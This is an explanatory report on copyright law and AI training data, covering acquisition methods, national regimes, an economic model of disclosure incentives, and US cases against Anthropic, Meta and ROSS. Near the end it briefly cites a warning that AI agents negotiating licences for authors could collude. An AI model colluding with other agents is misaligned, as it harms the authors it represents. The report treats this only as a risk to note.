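# How the law on training data affects what AI developers disclose and how they acquire data

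## What is training data, and which laws govern its use?

Training data is the text, computer code, images, audio and video from which an AI model learns. A model's training corpus is all the data used to train it, from the first large-scale training (pre-training) to the later, smaller rounds that fit it to particular tasks (fine-tuning). Much of this data is under copyright, which lets authors and publishers control who copies their work, and AI developers seldom tell the public in any detail what their corpora contain. Copyright law affects where developers get data, since some sources carry more legal risk than others. It also affects what they disclose, since an author who learns that a developer copied her book may have grounds to sue.

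A large language model, the kind used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software splits text into short units called tokens, gives the model a sequence of them and has it predict the next one. When the prediction is wrong, the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. A capable model needs an enormous number of these corrections, and therefore an enormous amount of text. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee, cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on about 13 trillion tokens, or 10 trillion words. It puts Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, at over 300 billion pages.

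Quality also matters, and copyrighted work is often the best material available. The evidence about Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is unusually good because three authors sued the company, and Judge William Alsup described what it had done in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Anthropic had concluded that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model, and it valued well-edited books for their writing. Alsup found that it could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers to repair bad examples, and energy for extra training.

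Some of the reasons outsiders care what is in a corpus have nothing to do with copyright. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) review experiments in which removing duplicate passages cut the amount of training text that models reproduced. They also note that benchmark scores are hard to interpret when nobody knows whether the test questions were in the training data.

### How developers obtain data

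The OECD stresses in *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training* that each way of collecting data has different consequences for developers and for the people whose work or information is collected. The most familiar method is web crawling, in which a program moves from page to page, downloading and storing what it finds. A developer can run its own crawler or download a dataset that someone else has compiled.

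Those datasets differ a good deal, as the UK Government explains in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Common Crawl stores the web pages themselves. LAION, a collection for training image models, holds captions and links to pictures that other sites host. The Pile combined many smaller text datasets, including Books3, a set of pirated books that has since gone offline. Anyone who downloads such a collection depends on the often patchy record of its provenance, meaning where each item came from and on what terms. Some compilers try to avoid this problem by using public-domain and openly licensed text, as in the eight-terabyte collection *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025).

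Anthropic acquired books in several ways. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, which contained 196,640 books. The company then took at least five million copies from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, both shadow libraries (websites offering pirated books or papers). Later it became wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, and in February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences, but let the conversations lapse and turned to distributors instead. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic obtained Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* from three pirate collections and by scanning a print copy, and the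 legal position of the same text depended on how the company had acquired it.

A developer can also pay for a licence. Licences usually limit what the developer may do with the material, and they may require attribution, reports on use or audits, so a licensor can learn far more about a corpus than the public does. Open licences, such as those on Wikipedia's text, cost nothing but often require attribution.

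Developers also get training data from their own customers or from other companies' customers. People who sign up to a social media platform typically grant it a licence to use their posts, and that licence may extend to AI training. Reddit, a discussion site, has partnerships that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. When a platform lets users decline, the option is not always easy to find. Developers can also use one model to generate training data for another. This synthetic data requires no new human-made material, although the model that generates it was trained on a corpus of its own.

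### Acquisition, training and output

Copyright law restricts particular acts, chiefly copying, and courts judge each act separately. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office therefore analyses data collection, training and output as separate points at which a developer may infringe.

Acquiring data usually means making a copy. A developer that crawls a site or downloads a dataset copies it onto its own machines, and needs a licence, a statutory exception or a defence to do so. If the data comes from a shadow library, the piracy is a separate legal issue. Buying a printed book is an ordinary sale, so the legal question is whether the developer may scan it. Disputes over licensed data concern whether the developer kept to the terms, and disputes over customers' data concern what the customers agreed to. Acquiring synthetic data raises few copyright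 problems unless the model that generates it reproduces protected work.

Training makes more copies, and Alsup described four kinds in the Anthropic case. Engineers made a working copy of each selected book, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and headers, then a tokenised copy, which software duplicated repeatedly during training. The authors contended that the finished model also held a compressed copy of each book, and Alsup assumed this was true without deciding it. He ruled that the training was fair use and that scanning the purchased books was too, for a different reason, but that Anthropic had no right to add pirated books to its library. He did not rule on Claude's output because the authors had not alleged that it reproduced their work.

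Memorisation connects training and output because the model stores training material closely enough to reproduce it. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) distinguishes this from regurgitation, the near-verbatim appearance of the stored material in an answer. Regurgitation is good evidence of memorisation, but a model may store a passage for which no user ever finds the right prompt. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the Copyright Office takes the view that a model's weights can themselves be an infringing copy if they hold enough protected expression.

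European courts have begun to face the same problem. In the German music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court treated the model's output of song lyrics as proof that it had memorised them. In England the High Court accepted that a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim against Stability AI because it saw no evidence that the company's image model contained Getty's works. Getty took that ruling to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The same month an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

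### Four kinds of copyright regime

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place generally applies. National rules on copying for AI training fall roughly into four types.

The United States has no statutory rule written for AI training. A developer that copies without permission relies on fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the work's market or value. This makes the law flexible, but a developer learns whether its copying was lawful only afterwards, if somebody sues. By March 2026 rightsholders had reportedly filed over 70 copyright cases, most of them involving fair use.

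The European Union's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to make a copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of works, where the user has lawful access to them. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 extends the permission to everyone, including commercial developers, but rightsholders can opt out, using a machine-readable signal for online material. Miners relying on Article 4 may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires.

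Stober and Dornis doubt that this exception covers generative AI at all. They argue that mining extracts patterns and knowledge from works, whereas generative training imitates works to produce more like them. If they are right, commercial developers in the EU need permission to use nearly all protected works. They acknowledge that this is a minority view, and it fits poorly with the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models) to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would be odd if the article did not apply to them.

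Japan has a broad exception with no general opt-out. Article 30-4 of its copyright act allows anyone to use a work for purposes such as data analysis, so long as the aim is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments the work expresses and the use does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Under official Japanese guidance, the exception does not cover generating material similar to protected works or copying databases that their owners sell specifically for analysis.

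The United Kingdom requires permission for commercial training. Section 29A of its copyright act allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Most respondents rejected it, and in March 2026 the government withdrew its preference for the exception and postponed reform. In October the chair of the parliamentary committee on culture and media, Caroline Dinenage, pointed out in a House of Commons letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), that ministers had yet to set out what regulation they intended. The large AI firms told the government that they train their foundation models outside the country, usually in the United States.

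These regimes depend on different facts, so a disclosure that is sufficient in one jurisdiction may be useless in another. A US court considers the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. A European publisher needs to know which sites a crawler visited and when, so that it can compare the dates with its own opt-out. In Japan the developer's purpose matters most, and in Britain the dispute is over whether there was a licence and where the copying happened. A statement that a model was trained on "publicly available web data" does not include this information.

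Laws other than copyright also apply to training data. Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, covers personal information in a corpus and requires organisations that collect it from people to tell them what it will be used for. Contract law governs licences, subscriptions and websites' terms of use. Trade secret law protects information that is commercially valuable because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The AI Act therefore lets providers withhold details that would compromise such secrets.

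### Levels of disclosure

A developer that does decide, or has to decide, what to reveal can choose among roughly five levels:

- a list of individual works, in which an author can look for her own book;
- a named list of datasets or web domains, such as Common Crawl or a newspaper's address;
- a general summary of the kinds of material, the amounts, the languages and the dates;
- confidential access, in which a court, regulator or auditor sees detailed records or the data itself and the public does not;
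- nothing.

Laws often require a mixture of general description and specific detail. The public summary required by the AI Act is mainly a general account, but in the official template providers also name their web crawlers and the main public datasets, though they don't have to list individual works. California's training data law, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of datasets, including their sources or owners. Britain has no such requirement. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* called for a statutory duty to disclose copyrighted works, and in August 2026 the government replied that it was still considering what part greater transparency should play.

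A dataset's name tells outsiders more when they can open the dataset. Because copies of Books3 had circulated, *The Atlantic* magazine was able to build a page where authors can search the collection for their own titles. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, labels developers that list proprietary sources separately from those whose named datasets are public. Naming Common Crawl helps less than it seems to, because developers select and filter its pages and the name does not show which ones they kept.

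Even developers of openly downloadable models mostly describe their training data only in general terms. Islam and Zaman checked 41 releases against fixed criteria and found that 37 adequately reported the size of the corpus, but only three adequately reported its breakdown by domain and two its breakdown by language. Meta published a list of named sources and their proportions with its first Llama model, but its reports on later Llama models had no equivalent.

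All of these levels concern transparency, which is what a developer tells others about its corpus. Auditability is separate and concerns whether anyone outside the company can check that account. A developer might publish a long list of sources that nobody can verify, or publish nothing but give an auditor the full data.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain why a description of training data is hard to check from the model alone. A model may have memorised a book without ever repeating it, and the same passage may occur in several sources. Questioning the model cannot reveal whether the people in the data gave consent. Confirming that a list of training data is complete is also much harder than confirming that the listed data was used, because the checker has to guess what might be missing before testing for it.

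Even a court can struggle to get the records. During discovery, when each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence, Anthropic gave the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing the mix of data used for its models, then later took it back. The dispute over the spreadsheet was still open when Alsup ruled on fair use. He noted that Anthropic could have volunteered the information and counted the gaps in the record against the company.

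## When does it pay a developer to reveal or hide its training data?

Anthropic took back its spreadsheet after authors had sued. Developers mostly decide what to disclose before any lawsuit, when they have to estimate what openness would cost them.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a developer has already trained a model on N copyrighted works without permission. Let p0 be the chance that, if it stays silent, rightsholders sue and prove that it used their works, and p1 the same chance if it publishes what it used. Let q be the chance that the use is unlawful, and s the cost per work, in damages or settlement, if it is. The expected liability is p0 × q × N × s for a silent developer and p1 × q × N × s for an open one. Disclosure therefore adds:

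(p1 − p0) × q × N × s

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, call such incentives perverse, since a company that documents its datasets may raise its chance of facing legal action. How much depends on the level of detail, and a phrase like "publicly available web data" barely raises it. The European Parliament has called for an itemised list of every protected work, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). Such a list would raise the chance of legal action far more than a general summary does. A company that discloses nothing may still be found out if its model reproduces a passage from its training data, an employee talks, or a plaintiff obtains records in discovery.

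Disclosure also informs competitors. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defined proprietary information as information whose release reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows, and a developer's choice of sources and filters may fit that definition. K denotes this loss. Companies scored in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) cited legal exposure when asked about data and trade secrets when asked about model details. They also needed lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree before releasing anything.

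A developer weighs these costs against the gains from openness, B. Some business customers prefer a supplier that can account for its data, outside researchers may find faults that the developer missed, and regulators may ask fewer questions. But much of the benefit goes to other people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers and auditors who lack information about training data find it harder to assess how that data affects a model's safety. A developer that publishes this information takes on all of the legal risk but gets only part of the benefit.

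Finally, where the law requires disclosure, silence carries an expected fine: the chance of a fine, f, times its size, F. Disclosure pays when:

B + f × F > (p1 − p0) × q × N × s + K

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion has used 500,000 works. Let s be $3,000, roughly what Anthropic paid per book to settle the authors' claims, and let q be 0.3, p0 0.2 and p1 0.7. The developer could owe $1.5 billion for the works, and disclosure adds (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.3 × $1.5 billion, or $225 million, to its expected liability. If a regulator can fine it up to 3% of its turnover, as under the AI Act, the maximum fine is also $1.5 billion. Leaving B and K aside, silence has a higher expected cost than disclosure once the developer thinks that fine is more than 15% likely.

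The 15% figure is based on the maximum fine. If the likely fine were a tenth of that, $150 million, staying silent would cost less than disclosing even if the fine were certain. California's training data law is weaker still. As Shen and colleagues explain, it names no enforcement agency, so the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court would have to count 90,000 violations to match the $225 million. Private plaintiffs cannot claim those penalties, and they must show that they lost money because of the failure to disclose, not just because of the copying. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally break the disclosure law to avoid more serious liability under copyright or privacy law. A developer that publishes a summary to satisfy a European regulator still risks that liability, because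 American plaintiffs can read the summary too.

The average added cost of $225 million also understates the danger of openness. If the authors' claims succeed or fail together, openness raises the developer's chance of a $1.5 billion bill from 6% to 21%, and a cautious board may give that risk more weight than the average suggests.

### How legal uncertainty changes the answer

The same figures with different values of q show what happens when the law is clearer. All amounts are illustrative.

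| Chance that the use is unlawful (q) | Expected liability if silent | Expected liability if open | Extra cost of disclosure | Chance of the maximum fine at which silence stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (almost certainly lawful) | $6 million | $21 million | $15 million | 1% |
| 0.3 (uncertain) | $90 million | $315 million | $225 million | 15% |
| 0.95 (almost certainly unlawful) | $285 million | $997.5 million | $712.5 million | 47.5% |

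For copying that has already happened, a developer's reason to hide its training data grows steadily with q. That reason is strongest when the copying is clearly illegal, and the table probably understates it there because American courts can award higher damages for wilful infringement. When the copying is clearly legal, most of the legal reason for secrecy disappears, but disclosure would still help competitors.

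The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) takes the common view that an unclear copyright regime discourages transparency, whereas the table suggests that a clear prohibition would discourage it more. Both can be true when a developer can still choose its data. If the use is plainly unlawful, a developer planning its next model may avoid the works or pay for them, and then it has nothing to hide. If the law is uncertain, it may decide that an unlicensed copy is worth the risk and keep quiet about it.

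Lawmakers can also change the other terms. Longpre and colleagues suggest a safe harbour for organisations that give regulators and the public the necessary information about their datasets, which would lower the liability that follows from openness. A legal presumption that a silent developer used the works would instead raise p0 towards p1. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, note that members of the European Parliament have pressed for a presumption against developers that developers could rebut by being transparent. If silence and openness led to the same chance of losing in court, a developer would have no legal reason under the formula to stay silent.

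### Choosing data and disclosure together

Suppose the developer in the example has not yet trained its model and could license all 500,000 works for $400 each, or $200 million in total. With q at 0.3, it expects unlicensed use to cost $90 million if it stays silent and $315 million if it discloses. So it will copy the works if it can stay silent and license them if it must disclose. With these figures, the same is true for any q between about 0.19 and 0.67. Below that range, unlicensed use is cheaper than a licence even if the developer discloses. Above it, a licence is cheaper even if the developer stays silent.

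A disclosure rule is also easier to enforce when the developer can license the data. Licensing costs the developer $110 million more than silent copying, so a 7% chance of the $1.5 billion fine is enough to make it license instead. That is about half the chance needed to make it reveal copying it has already done. A disclosure mandate should therefore do more to change what developers acquire next than to reveal past copying.

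Getting a licence takes time as well as money. Jurcys and Fenwick quote an investor in the AI music company Suno, who said that if the company had signed deals with record labels at the start, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it". Suno and its competitor Udio used copyrighted recordings without permission, and later reached settlements and licensing deals with rightsholders including Warner. By copying first, a young company can delay paying for its training data until rightsholders sue.

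Most developers draw on many sources, and the comparison comes out differently for each. A newspaper group can test a chatbot for its own articles, has lawyers, and can license a whole archive in one negotiation, so its p0 is high and the cost of reaching a deal with it is low. A blogger is unlikely to notice the copying or to be able to afford a lawsuit, and tracking her down might cost more than her posts are worth. A developer that cares only about cost would do best to license the newspaper and scrape the blog. It will then announce the licence, which does it no harm in court and makes it look responsible, and keep quiet about the scraping. However, every licence it signs helps other rightsholders argue that a market for training data exists and that unlicensed copying damages it, which bears on the fourth fair use factor.

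### Why silence does not give developers away

Customers could, in principle, punish a seller's silence even if no law required disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so any seller with apples in the box does better by giving the number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but cannot misreport them. Buyers who can detect that he is withholding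 something assume the worst, so he does best by telling them everything.

If what economists call unravelling happened with training data, the developer with a fully licensed corpus would disclose first, to distinguish itself. The developer with the next cleanest corpus would then look bad if it stayed silent, so it would disclose too, and so on down to the developer with the most pirated books, so no disclosure law would be needed.

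Nothing like this has happened among frontier AI developers. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) describes training data as still particularly opaque, with little disclosure on copyright and licensing. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight assumptions behind the unravelling result, and the market for AI models does not meet several of them.

One condition for this process is that disclosure does not itself harm the discloser. The apple seller who admits to having six apples loses only the chance to pass them off as more, whereas a developer that admits to using six pirated collections gives evidence against itself. But this harm is small for a developer with a clean corpus, so it can explain only why the process would stop early, not why the cleanest developers gain so little by disclosing first.

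The reason probably lies with the buyers, who must be willing to pay for quality. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter gets the same letter whether or not the developer paid the novelists whose books it used for training. Rightsholders care most about where the data came from, and they are mostly not the customers. Leaving out unlicensed books may even reduce the model's quality, in which case a customer who chose clean data would be paying extra for a worse model.

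Buyers must also be able to check what the seller tells them. Anyone can open a box and count the apples, but Grossman pointed out that a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor is too vague to verify. A developer's claim that "We respect copyright" is too vague in the same way. Even a precise list of datasets helps a customer little, because it is hard to find out what the list omits.

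Finally, the pressure to disclose depends on buyers treating silence as bad news, and people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran laboratory games in which one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company's lawyers may be warier than laboratory subjects, but customers of AI developers get little feedback, since they seldom learn what a corpus contained. Silence can also be innocent, because a developer with lawful data might stay silent to protect its trade secrets.

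A law that requires developers to disclose what they know about their data works even if customers aren't suspicious of developers who stay silent, but it can also lead developers to learn less. Dranove and Jin describe models in which sellers who must disclose whatever they know choose to find out less. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects. Similarly, a developer that must report the copyright status of its data has a reason not to investigate it, and may keep poorer records of where the data came from than it would have without the law.

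The best evidence for the unravelling argument comes from sales to businesses. A company that uses AI-generated pictures in its advertisements could face a copyright claim itself, so it has a reason to pay for clean data. Adobe launched its Firefly image model on this basis in 2023. It trained the model on licensed stock images and public-domain work, and offered business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost if a rightsholder sues them over the output. Grossman's theory explains why such a promise is convincing. When buyers cannot verify quality, a seller can offer a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down or, in this case, a copyright claim. An indemnity should cost a developer more if its data is riskier, so buyers can learn something about the data from the offer without seeing the corpus.

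This exception may grow as more businesses build products on AI, but an indemnity can also replace disclosure. Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend business users of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims, and it did not have to publish the training corpus to do so. Protected customers have no further reason to ask where the data came from. A large developer may also offer an indemnity because it can afford the lawsuits, whatever its data is like. Authors, who are not party to the contract, learn nothing from it about the data.

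### Disclosure as a basis for bargaining

If customers will not pay for provenance, developers and authors might still reach a deal with each other. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient result whichever of them initially holds the legal right. If a book is worth more to the developer than the harm that training does to its author, there is a price that suits both. Disclosure helps because an author cannot bargain with a company that she does not know is using her work. Jurcys and Fenwick describe this as the rationale for Europe's transparency rules, because creators who know that a developer used their works can enforce their rights or demand a deal.

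The argument assumes, first, that the author has something to sell. Shen and colleagues point out that if training is fair use, transparency will not protect creators. An author could then learn from a published list that the developer used her book, but she could do nothing about it. A developer may still pay for convenient access, but an author whose book is already in the corpus has little to offer.

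It also assumes that bargaining costs little. If finding the owner and agreeing terms cost only $500 per work, the developer in the example would spend $250 million on its 500,000 works before paying any author, which is more than it expects to lose by copying them openly or silently at q = 0.2. In Gans's 2024 working paper on copyright policy for generative AI, the effect of copyright protection depends on the model's scale. If a model is small enough for its developer to negotiate with content providers, protection is better for society than no protection. For large models, where negotiation is prohibitive, either could be better. In the published version, *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gans finds that a mechanism applied after the fact, like fair use, can do better than both.

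Most of these costs remain after a developer discloses its training data. Disclosure tells an author whom to approach, but the two sides must still establish who owns the rights, agree on a price and enforce the terms. The author does not always own the rights. Jurcys and Fenwick recall that Taylor Swift could not control her early recordings because she had assigned the rights to her label. A label can also license its artists' recordings to an AI company on terms the artists dislike.

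The deals signed so far suggest that disclosure matters less to bargaining than its advocates hope. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 licensing agreements between rightsholders and AI companies by April 2026. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, reportedly worth over $250 million, dates from May 2024, before the EU or California required any developer to publish a summary of its training data. Large publishers could guess that developers wanted their archives, and they had the staff to negotiate. Individual authors would learn the most from disclosure, but they also face the highest bargaining costs. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents negotiate for them, but warn that such agents could collude or fail to coordinate.

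Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, is more pessimistic about private deals. He expects creators to ask too much for their data and AI firms to offer too little, and he considers one-to-one negotiation infeasible at the scale of the internet. He also cites evidence that creators produce less after learning that AI developers are training on their works. Disclosure without payment could therefore shrink the supply of new material that both sides need.

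Peukert prefers a statutory licence, under which anyone may train on protected works and pays a royalty that an independent authority sets. Since training would be lawful, q would fall almost to zero for developers that paid, and so would their legal cost of disclosure. But royalties might give them a new reason to hide data. If the royalty depended on how many works a developer used, the developer would save money by reporting fewer, and the authority would need some way to check.

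## How have American copyright lawsuits changed what developers do?

Developers need some idea of how likely a court is to find their copying unlawful before they use works without permission or admit to having done so. American judges have now ruled on such copying in cases against Anthropic, Meta and ROSS Intelligence, a legal search company. Their rulings differ because the companies got the works in different ways, built different products and faced plaintiffs with different evidence. The lawsuits also made public much that developers had kept private.

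### How the four factors apply to training

Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. Judges weigh the four statutory factors together.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. It favors copying that is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose, and weighs against copying that is commercial and does the same job as the original. The staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee set out the developers' argument that a novel entertains readers, whereas training on it teaches a model patterns of language, and that the training copy never reaches a reader. Critics answer that models sometimes reproduce passages, so they must have kept some of the author's expression as well as the patterns.

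The second fair use factor, the nature of the work, gives novels and songs more protection than factual writing. The third is the amount copied. Developers copy whole books, which can weigh against fair use, but judges ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose, and training needs complete texts in bulk.

Judges disagree most about the fourth factor, the effect on the market for the work. A copyright owner can claim that a model repeats her work, so people read the output instead of buying the original, or that she lost the licence fee the developer should have paid. She can also claim market dilution, which means that the model lets people produce so many rival works that hers sells less, even if none of them copies it.

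A claim for lost licence fees can be circular. If training is fair use, the developer needs no licence and the owner has lost nothing, so counting lost fees as evidence against fair use presumes that training is not fair use. The federal appeals court in New York faced this problem in a 1994 case that publishers brought against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost fees only in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and it found such a market because publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. Under that test, each AI licence strengthens other rightsholders' claims by helping to show that a market exists.

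### Bartz v. Anthropic: lawful training, unlawful library

In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled separately on each way Anthropic had used the authors' books. He called training "exceedingly transformative". He compared the authors' fear of competition from Claude's output to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce rival books. He also held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market in training licences. The filters Anthropic used to keep Claude from repeating protected text to users helped its case.

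Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic destroyed each printed copy it owned and kept one searchable file in its place, so the number of copies stayed the same. It did not share the files outside the company.

Alsup found no such justification for the pirated files. Anthropic had collected them for a permanent, general-purpose library and kept some even after deciding not to train on them, so he treated the library as a separate use. He found that each pirated copy replaced a sale, and that buying the same book later did not cancel the liability, though it might reduce the damages. He doubted that any developer could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it.

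Anthropic had changed its methods before this ruling, and before the authors sued in August 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had at first wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. By early 2024, with authors already suing OpenAI and Meta, the company was hiring people to buy and scan books. So the prospect of liability was enough to change how Anthropic acquired new books, but not to make it delete the old ones, which ended up costing it $1.5 billion.

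Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer does best to buy one copy of each book, scan it, keep the file in-house and filter the model's output. It does not have to ask the author, who earns nothing from the sale if the copy is second-hand.

### The settlement

In July 2025 Judge Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. A book counted only if it had a standard identifying number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Those conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced about seven million files to 482,460 works.

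American law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of the owner's losses. Anthropic therefore faced damages of between about $362 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion in instalments over two years. This came to about $3,100 a work before lawyers' fees, roughly four times the legal minimum.

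On 20 July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Judge Alsup retired, gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. By then authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the works covered, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

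Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them, unless another legal duty requires it to keep them. This requirement does not cover the scanned books or any model. Destroying the file of a pirated book does not change any model that learned from it, and the California staff paper says there seems to be no practical way to remove particular works from a trained model, because what the model learned from them may be spread across billions of weights.

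Outsiders can't tell which of Anthropic's models were trained on the pirated copies. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic used them to train Claude. At the time of the settlement, *The New York Times* reported Anthropic's statement that it had not used pirated works to build any publicly released model. The company's training records remain confidential, so authors who received a cheque still can't tell which account applies to their books.

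The settlement covers only past conduct and only the listed works. It gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over anything Claude produces. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training. Some owners thought the payment was too low. In December 2025, a group of writers who preferred to sue individually, including the journalist John Carreyrou, filed a lawsuit against Anthropic and five other AI companies.

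### Kadrey v. Meta: a win on a thin record

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a case that 13 authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had brought against Meta over its Llama models. Meta had also taken books from shadow libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that the authors had made "the wrong arguments" and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

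Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. He rejected both kinds of market harm the authors had relied on. Llama would not repeat more than about 50 words from any of their books, even when an expert tried to make it, and he found the claim for lost licence fees circular. He thought copyright owners would often win such cases by arguing market dilution, because one person with a model can produce countless competing books. For the same reason, he considered Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write a poor one. Readers would still buy Agatha Christie, but a flood of machine-written mysteries might keep the next Christie from finding an audience. The 13 authors had barely raised dilution and had no evidence of it, whereas Meta had an expert analysis that found no effect on their sales.

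Critics of the dilution theory argue that copyright lets an author stop others from copying her expression but has never protected her from rivals who write their own books in the same genre.

Chhabria also treated piracy differently, judging the downloading together with the training it was for, so Meta's use of shadow libraries did not decide the case. He left open a claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to other people, as file-sharing software commonly does while it downloads.

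A developer that expects courts to follow Chhabria's approach has less reason to buy books than one that expects them to follow Alsup's, but more reason to hire economists and to make sure that its model does not reproduce the books' text. Its legal position also gets worse as its product succeeds, because a model that many people use to write novels or news would give copyright owners the evidence that Kadrey and the other plaintiffs lacked.

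### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS: copying to build a substitute

ROSS lost the first case on AI training to reach a US appeals court. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion. ROSS wanted to build a search engine to answer lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million opinions, which nobody owns.

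In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to give it examples of good answers. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the contractors labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial court found that the contractors had copied 2,243 headnotes.

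The appeals court upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor. On the first factor, ROSS argued that it used the headnotes only in training, so its users never saw them. The judges thought this made little difference, because Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. The second factor slightly favoured ROSS, because headnotes are published and largely factual. On the third, ROSS said that it had copied a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court held that it did not need to copy any, because it could have written questions from the free opinions. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

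ROSS's lawyer told the Third Circuit that the case called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution" (hearing transcript, 2026). Judge Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and noted that ROSS's system was not generative and returned only existing text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties in generative AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, argues that the fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour fair use, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

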